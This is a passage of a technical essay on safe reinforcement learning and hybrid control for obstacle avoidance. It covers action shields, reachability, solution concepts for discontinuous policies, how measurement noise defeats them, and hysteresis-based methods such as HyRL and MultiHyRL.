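| DQN limited to allowed actions | 96.3% | 17.9 |
| Random allowed action as replacement | 95.4% | 21.4 |
| Nearest allowed action | 95.0% | 19.8 |
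| Penalty for collisions only | 33.8% | 22.9 |

All the methods except DQN are built on TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. The largest gap is between the penalty method and all the others. This is a reason for caution about MUPO, which also relies on a penalty, although the tasks and algorithms differ too much for a direct comparison. Letting a critic choose the interval had no clear advantage over joining the intervals and led to longer routes.

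Agents that avoided collisions did not always reach their destination. When Grams trained agents without obstacles and then added some, many went round in circles. The agent proposed a forbidden angle, the replacement angle led it back to a similar state, and it proposed the forbidden angle again. Choosing the replacement at random made circling less common, and it did not occur with DQN.

Grams's method checks only one step ahead, so a vehicle with limited steering can reach a state where a crash is inevitable. There is then no safe action to project onto, and when no allowed action is left, the method picks a random action from the full range. Projection can enforce a state-wise constraint only if the allowed actions are those that keep the vehicle in the safe set, which must be computed first.

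## Which guarantees survive a jump, and the problem of measurement noise

Projecting a policy's actions onto the set of safe actions can make the policy jump and still keep a vehicle safe, because the usual discrete-time safety proof does not require the policy to be continuous.

### Safety by induction

Suppose time runs in discrete steps and $S$ is a set of permitted states. If the policy chooses an action that keeps the state in $S$ at every state in $S$, then a run that starts in $S$ never leaves it. This follows by induction, since the run starts in $S$ and each step keeps it there. The proof doesn't require similar actions at neighbouring states, so the guarantee holds even if the policy is discontinuous. It also holds for policies that randomise or use memory, provided that every action they might take keeps the state in $S$.

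If the vehicle picks a lateral speed every 0.1 time units, $S$ can consist of the states with $|y|\ge x-0.6$ ahead of the obstacle, those with $|y|\ge0.4$ beside it, and everything behind it. At $x=0.6$ and $y=0.05$, the next height must be at least 0.1 from the centre line, so the vehicle must steer up at 0.5 or more. At $y=-0.05$ it must steer down at 0.5 or more, and at $y=0$ it can choose only 1 or −1. Every policy that obeys these limits jumps at $y=0$, and every such policy is safe. (In general, the test must also cover the motion between steps. Here the vehicle moves at most 0.1 sideways per step, so it cannot cut through the obstacle from one side to the other.)

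A shield is a program that runs this test on each action the policy proposes and replaces any action that fails. It tests the vehicle's current state, whereas a grid certificate, such as the one by Berkenkamp and colleagues, tests selected states in advance and needs a Lipschitz policy to cover the states in between.

To find $S$, one can compute a reachability value for each state. Let $h$ be positive exactly on the forbidden states and let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the vehicle takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value is

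$$V(s)=\max\Big\{h(s),\;\min_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

which is the highest $h$ that the vehicle will meet if it acts as well as possible. The safe set contains the states with $V\le0$. If $h$ is the vehicle's depth inside the obstacle, then $V=x-0.6-|y|$ ahead of it. At $x=0.9$ and $y=0.2$ this is 0.1, so even the best steering leaves the vehicle 0.1 inside the edge. The corner at $y=0$, which rules $V$ out as a control barrier function, does no harm here, because a shield needs only the values of $V$ at the possible next states.

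A shield needs a model that predicts where each action leads, or at least a set of states that contains the outcome. Suppose gusts can change the vehicle's lateral speed by up to 0.2 in either direction. The shield must then use a top lateral speed of 0.8, so a vehicle on the centre line has to commit to a side by $x=0.5$ instead of 0.6. If the model is wrong, the guarantee fails whether or not the policy is continuous. For example, if the model's top lateral speed is 1 but the vehicle's is 0.9, the shield may let the vehicle wait until $x=0.6$, after which it can move only 0.36 sideways and crashes.

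With a statistical model, the guarantee becomes a limit on the probability of leaving $S$. If each step leaves $S$ with probability at most 0.1%, ten steps leave it with probability at most 1%. Exact values of $V$ also require a lot of computation. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and $10^{12}$ for six. A neural network can approximate $V$ with less computation, but the guarantee then depends on the network's errors.

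### What counts as a solution in continuous time

The step-by-step proof does not apply in continuous time, where a jump in the policy can leave the equation of motion without a solution. In the earlier example, a policy that steers at full speed towards the centre line from both sides has no trajectory from $y=0$. Sontag uses the same equation to explain why control theory needs a broader definition of a solution. He discusses two such definitions, and the vehicle is safe under only one of them.

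Suppose the vehicle steers away from the centre line, at $u=1$ if $y\ge0$ and at $u=-1$ if $y<0$.

Filippov's definition replaces the velocity at each state with the smallest closed convex set that contains the limits of the velocities as nearby states approach it, ignoring states with total volume zero. A Filippov solution is a path whose velocity belongs to this set at almost every moment. Away from $y=0$ the set contains one lateral speed, but at $y=0$ it contains every speed from −1 to 1. The vehicle may therefore stay on the centre line for any length of time before it leaves in either direction. If it leaves at $x=0.7$, it is only 0.3 from the centre line when it reaches the obstacle, and it crashes.

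Moving the jump or adding more jumps does not help. As with continuous policies, the heights that Filippov solutions reach at $x=1$, taken over all starts, form an interval that includes the middle of the obstacle. Under this definition, every policy that depends only on the state therefore fails from some start. Sontag reports that, similarly, a discontinuous policy can stabilise a system at a target in Filippov's sense only if the system meets Brockett's condition. The shopping cart does not meet this condition, so a discontinuous policy cannot stabilise it in this sense.

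**Sample-and-hold solutions.** Here the vehicle measures its state at a series of moments and holds each action constant until the next measurement, so a trajectory exists despite the jump. From $y=0$ the vehicle steers up, measures a positive height, steers up again and reaches $y=1$ in time. From every other start it also ends at least 1 from the centre line. This is true however short the intervals are, so the policy is safe.

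Clarke, Ledyaev, Sontag and Subbotin proved that if from each start some sequence of actions brings a system to its target without a large detour, then a single sample-and-hold policy, possibly discontinuous, brings it there from every start as long as it samples fast enough. The theorem doesn't cover obstacles.

Computers control vehicles by sampling and holding, so this definition fits practice better. But Filippov's extra solutions still matter, because measurement errors can produce motion very close to them.

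### How measurement errors defeat a jump

Suppose the vehicle measures its height with an error of up to 0.1 and steers at 1 or −1 according to the sign of the measurement. An adversary who controls the error can then keep the vehicle on course for the obstacle from any start within 0.1 of the centre line, which is 12.5% of uniform starts. When the vehicle is above the line, the adversary makes it measure a height below the line, so it steers down. When it is below, the adversary does the reverse. With fast sampling, the vehicle zigzags along the centre line into the obstacle. If the error is at most 0.001, the adversary can do this from only 0.125% of starts, but any error limit above zero leaves some starts unsafe.

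A continuous policy is no better protected. Under the ramp $u=Ky$, if the vehicle starts anywhere within 0.1 of the centre line, the adversary can keep the measured height at 0, so the vehicle drives straight on.

Errors in steering do much less harm than errors in the measured state. If the vehicle measures its height correctly but its actual lateral speed differs from the chosen speed by up to 0.1, it still ends at least 0.9 from the centre line. Sontag also notes that the discontinuous policies from the theorem above tolerate small errors in the actions and the model.

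No adversary is necessary. Suppose each measurement has an independent error, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. At a height $y$ within 0.1 of the centre line, the vehicle steers up with probability $0.5+5y$, so its average lateral speed is

$$(0.5+5y)-(0.5-5y)=10y .$$

With fast sampling, the measurement errors average out and the vehicle moves as if it were following the continuous ramp with $K=10$. So it crashes from about one in 9,000 uniformly drawn starts, even though its policy is discontinuous.

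A vehicle that starts exactly on the centre line crashes more often with faster sampling. It crashes in about 0.2% of runs with a measurement every 0.01 time units, and in about 1% with one every 0.001. The random errors push it off the line, but they cancel more completely at higher sampling rates.

Measurement errors can also make a shield fail. At $x=0.6$, the shield lets a vehicle that measures $y=0.1$ steer at 0, since that keeps the measured position in the safe set. If the true height is 0, a crash is then inevitable. A shield could allow only actions that are safe for every height consistent with the measurement, but at $x=0.6$ and a measured height of 0, no such action exists. Steering up fails from −0.1, and steering down fails from 0.1.

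### Remembering a side

The vehicle can avoid these crashes by remembering which side it chose. It stores "up" or "down", steers that way at full speed, and switches only when it measures a height more than $h$ from the centre line on the other side, a rule known as hysteresis. If the measurement error is at most 0.1, any $h$ from 0.1 to 0.5 gets the vehicle past the obstacle from every start, whichever side it stores at first.

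To see this, suppose the vehicle begins with "up":

1. It changes to "down" only if it measures a height below $-h$. The true height is then below $0.1-h$, which is at most 0.
2. It cannot change back. That would need a measurement above $h$, and so a true height above $h-0.1\ge0$, but the vehicle is below the centre line and moving down.
3. If it never changes, its first measurement was at least $-h$, so it started at $-h-0.1$ or higher. It reaches the obstacle at a height of at least $0.9-h$, which is at least 0.4 because $h\le0.5$.
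4. If it does change, it does so within 0.2 time units, since by then it would have climbed to at least $0.1-h$, too high for an error to cause a change. That leaves at least 0.8 time units to steer down from below the centre line, so it ends more than 0.8 below it.

The same argument works with the sides reversed. For errors up to $e$, the threshold $h$ must lie between $e$ and $0.6-e$, so this rule tolerates errors up to 0.3. If the vehicle takes its initial side from its first measurement, $h$ has no upper limit in this task. The threshold is then useful only if something later pushes the vehicle to the other side.

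The jump is still there. With exact measurements and "up" as the first side, the vehicle passes above if it starts at $-h$ and below if it starts any lower. But a measurement error can change which side it passes on only for starts within 0.1 of $-h$, and from all of those it can pass safely on either side.

Real measurement errors may be unbounded. If they are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.05, a vehicle steering up from the centre line wrongly changes sides with probability 2.3% per measurement for $h=0.1$ and about one in a billion for $h=0.3$. A threshold in the middle of the permitted range is therefore better than one at either end.

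Sontag describes another remedy, holding each choice for a minimum time so that the system is far enough from the jump for the next measurement to be reliable. For the vehicle, 0.2 time units is enough. If it starts at 0.09 and wrongly steers down, it is at −0.11 when it next measures its height, and an error of 0.1 can no longer make it steer back up.

He also proves a general version of this for systems that can reach a target from any starting point. If the intervals between measurements are short enough to control the system but long compared with the error, the system ends up near its target, though not necessarily at it. A more elaborate controller keeps an internal model of the system, compares the model's prediction with the noisy measurements and resets the prediction only when the two differ substantially.

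Without memory or a minimum holding time, robustness is harder to get. Sontag reports that some policy can tolerate small measurement errors at arbitrarily fast sampling exactly when the system has a continuously differentiable control-Lyapunov function, which is a smooth measure of distance to the target that some action can always reduce. If the velocity also depends linearly on the action, apart from a drift that the action doesn't affect, then the target can also be reached with a policy that is continuous everywhere except perhaps at the target. So if every policy that reaches the target in such a system must jump somewhere else, none of them can tolerate small measurement errors at arbitrarily fast sampling. Some systems whose velocity depends on products of actions also need a discontinuous policy, but they have one that tolerates small errors.

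### HyRL

de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, combine hysteresis with learned policies. Their method, HyRL, has seven steps:

1. Train a policy on the whole task with any standard algorithm.
2. Find its critical points, where two runs that start close together go opposite ways.
3. Divide the states into two sets that meet only at these points.
4. Assign each set the part of the trained policy that applies there.
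5. Extend each set across the critical points by running the system backwards in time under that set's policy.
6. Train a new policy on each extended set.
7. Store which policy is active, and switch only when the state leaves that policy's extended set.

For the vehicle, the extended sets would be the heights above $-h$ and those below $h$, and steps 5 and 6 would train the "up" policy for heights a little below the centre line. Neither new policy has to contain the jump, so ordinary continuous networks are enough. According to de Priester and colleagues, training them should take no more computation than training the original, because each can start from the original network and has an easier task.

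HyRL was tested on two tasks, with measurement noise of magnitude 0.1. In one, a point on a circle must move to a target. The original policy was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. This policy took the shorter way round from each side, so its critical point was directly opposite the target, and the noise kept the moving point stuck there. With HyRL, the extended sets overlapped by 0.26π, or about 0.82 radians, and the moving point reached the target from all five starting angles, whichever policy was active at first.

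The other task closely resembles the one in this vehicle example. A vehicle moves forward at speed 1 and chooses a lateral speed from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 to get past an obstacle. A policy trained with DQN steered past the obstacle from $y=0.15$ and $y=-0.15$ but crashed from $y=0$. HyRL avoided the crash under the same noise. DQN's policy can jump, so this confirms that a jump alone does not protect against noise. MUPO's gate has the same weakness because it chooses a side from the current state, without memory.

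de Priester and colleagues claim that the policy is robust if the overlap is wider than the expected magnitude of the noise. They support this with the construction and the simulations but don't prove it, and if errors can reach that magnitude in both directions, the overlap must be twice as wide. Suppose the overlap runs from −0.055 to 0.055, a width of 0.11, and the error is up to 0.1. At $y=0$ a measured height of −0.1 makes the vehicle change to "down", and one of 0.1 makes it change back. With fast sampling, an adversary can hold it near the centre line from any start within 0.045. The thresholds calculated above, with $h$ at least 0.1, give an overlap of at least 0.2.

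The circle test easily meets this stricter condition. In the obstacle test, the vehicle could pass on either side from both $y=0.055$ and $y=-0.055$, depending on the first policy, so the overlap was at least 0.11 wide.

### Many obstacles

HyRL needs a separate analysis for each layout of obstacles. *MultiHyRL* (de Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024) trains on one obstacle and reuses the result for many. The vehicle controls its forward speed and turning. It receives its distance to the goal, its heading error and a 64 × 64 overhead image of the obstacles in a square of side 2 around it.

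After initial training with PPO, the method searches for critical points by simulation. It places a pair of starting positions on opposite sides of each point in a grid, runs the policy from both and keeps the points where the two runs diverge strongly. It then groups these points into clusters, moves the two starting positions in each pair closer together and repeats. A classifier uses the results to divide positions into those for passing clockwise, those for passing anticlockwise and an overlap where either is possible.

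MultiHyRL stores which obstacle the vehicle is avoiding as well as the side on which to pass it. The regions assigned to different obstacles also overlap, because noise at a shared boundary could otherwise make the vehicle switch back and forth between obstacles. The gaps between obstacles must be more than about 2.8 so that only one appears in the image, and each obstacle must be more than about 1.4 from the goal.

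de Priester and colleagues compared this method with the original PPO policy in layouts with 8 and 10 obstacles. They used four noise settings: none, position errors of 0.2, heading errors of 0.3 radians, and smaller errors in both (0.05 and 0.1). The error changed sign at every measurement, 20 times per second. This is a demanding test for a policy without memory, because near a jump the errors make it steer alternately left and right. Their plots show the PPO policy getting stuck in front of obstacles from many starts. MultiHyRL reached the goal from every start they plotted, although its routes were usually slightly longer when there was no noise.

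Even without noise, the PPO policy also got stuck from a few starting points. The paper attributes this to the policy's continuity, so a second group has found the kind of failure that Zou and colleagues describe. Here the vehicle stopped in front of the obstacle instead of hitting it, as expected when a vehicle controls its own forward speed.

The evidence is limited to plotted trajectories, without success rates, and a comparison with PPO alone. The measurement errors affect the vehicle's estimated position and heading, and the simulator draws the image from that estimate, so the tests do not cover a blurred or altered image. The vehicle's heading creates another forced jump, because a vehicle facing directly away from its goal can turn either way. de Priester and colleagues note this jump but leave it to the method from the circle task.

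They also expect the problem in tasks where no obstacle forces a jump. A robot that can put an object into either of two equally distant boxes may keep switching between them, which wastes time even though both choices are good.

### Controllers with proofs

Control theorists have proved that some controllers with memory are safe. These controllers do not learn, but they show what a learned policy would have to achieve. In the 2019 design by Berkane and colleagues for one spherical obstacle, the controller sets the vehicle's velocity directly and has three modes. In one mode the vehicle heads straight for the goal, and in the other two it slides around the obstacle. In a sliding mode, the controller removes the part of the velocity that points towards or away from the obstacle's centre, so the vehicle's distance from the centre stays constant.

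The vehicle starts sliding around the obstacle when it is close and heading for the goal would bring it closer to the obstacle. Suppose the obstacle has radius 1, its centre is 3 from the goal, and the vehicle approaches from the side directly opposite the goal. With one permitted choice of settings, the vehicle starts sliding at a distance of 1.2 from the centre. After about 114 degrees around the obstacle, heading for the goal would no longer bring the vehicle closer to the obstacle, but it keeps sliding until about 126 degrees. This hysteresis of about 12 degrees prevents a small disturbance from sending the vehicle straight back into the sliding mode.

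Two sliding modes are necessary because each has a point near the obstacle where the vehicle would stall. These points differ, so at least one mode works wherever the vehicle has to start sliding. Two modes are enough in any number of dimensions from two up, so a drone can get around a ball with two modes even though the shortest routes from behind the ball go off in every direction.

Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, extend the design to any number of ellipsoidal obstacles that don't touch. They prove that a vehicle that starts outside the obstacles always stays outside them, whatever mode it begins in. This guarantee is state-wise, and jumping between modes does not weaken it. Guaranteeing that the vehicle also reaches the goal requires more space between the obstacles. Without that space, the vehicle can make long detours around flat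 obstacles and, from some starts, never arrive.

Their proof assumes a vehicle whose velocity the controller sets directly. Wang and Tayebi (2024) note in *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* that earlier designs of this kind covered only such vehicles and linear systems. Their theory covers systems whose velocity is a drift plus a term linear in the action, but in their obstacle-avoidance application the controller again sets velocity directly.

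Their controller stores a variable $\theta$ and uses a function $V(x,\theta)$ that measures how far the system is from its goal. (This $V$ is unrelated to the reachability value.) The controller switches to another permitted value of $\theta$ when doing so would lower $V$ by at least a fixed amount $\delta$. Between switches, $\theta$ can change gradually, but $V$ never rises. Since $V$ is also never negative, the number of switches is at most the starting value of $V$ divided by $\delta$, so the controller cannot switch back and forth forever. With a starting value of 1 and $\delta=0.2$, it can switch at most five times.

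Wang and Tayebi prove that the system reaches its goal from every starting point if such a switch is available at every point other than the goal where the system could get stuck. They also show how to smooth the action so that the command to the motors no longer jumps when the stored variable switches.

### Difficulties with learned switches

These proofs rely on known dynamics and known obstacle shapes, whereas HyRL and MultiHyRL must find the jump set of a learned policy. The computation needed for a grid search grows quickly with the number of variables. With 20 values per variable, a grid over a vehicle's position and heading has 8,000 points, but one over a drone's position and velocity in three dimensions has 64 million, and each point needs several simulated runs. For systems that cannot start from arbitrary states, de Priester and colleagues suggest using runs recorded during training,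 but this works only if training visited the critical regions often enough.

The shape of the jump set can also be a problem. Both methods divide the states into two sets. This works for a choice between left and right, but not for the drone facing a drum, because its best policy jumps only on the drum's axis. De Priester and colleagues leave three-dimensional tasks to future work.

A moving obstacle can make the stored side dangerous. Suppose the obstacle moves up at speed 0.7, and the vehicle starts level with its centre and has "up" stored. Relative to the obstacle, the vehicle climbs at only 0.3, so it gains 0.3 of the 0.4 it needs and crashes. It never measures a relative height below $-h$, so it never changes sides, although steering down would have cleared the obstacle easily. The vehicle needs another rule for changing sides while the other side is still open, such as one based on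 a separate reachability value for each side.

In one simulation with position errors of 0.2, MultiHyRL avoided every moving obstacle, while the PPO policy hit some. De Priester and colleagues assume that obstacles move more slowly than the vehicle. The example above meets that assumption and still ends in a crash, but their vehicle can stop and turn around, which gives it more ways to escape.

Verification becomes easier once a method has divided the states, because one can check each side separately. A vehicle that steers up throughout is safe if $y\ge x-0.6$ ahead of the obstacle, and one that steers down throughout is safe if $y\le0.6-x$. The policy is constant within each of these regions, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, and even a grid certificate that requires a Lipschitz policy would apply. One still has to check that the vehicle is in the right region after every change of side and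 that it eventually stops changing sides.

The same check explains the limits on $h$. At the start, the two regions overlap in a band 1.2 wide, from −0.6 to 0.6. The two thresholds are $2h$ apart, and each needs an outer margin of 0.1 for measurement error, so $2h+0.2\le1.2$ and $h$ can be at most 0.5. The overlap shrinks as the vehicle approaches the obstacle and vanishes at $x=0.6$. If the vehicle first has to choose a side near that point, it has almost no room for error, even with memory.
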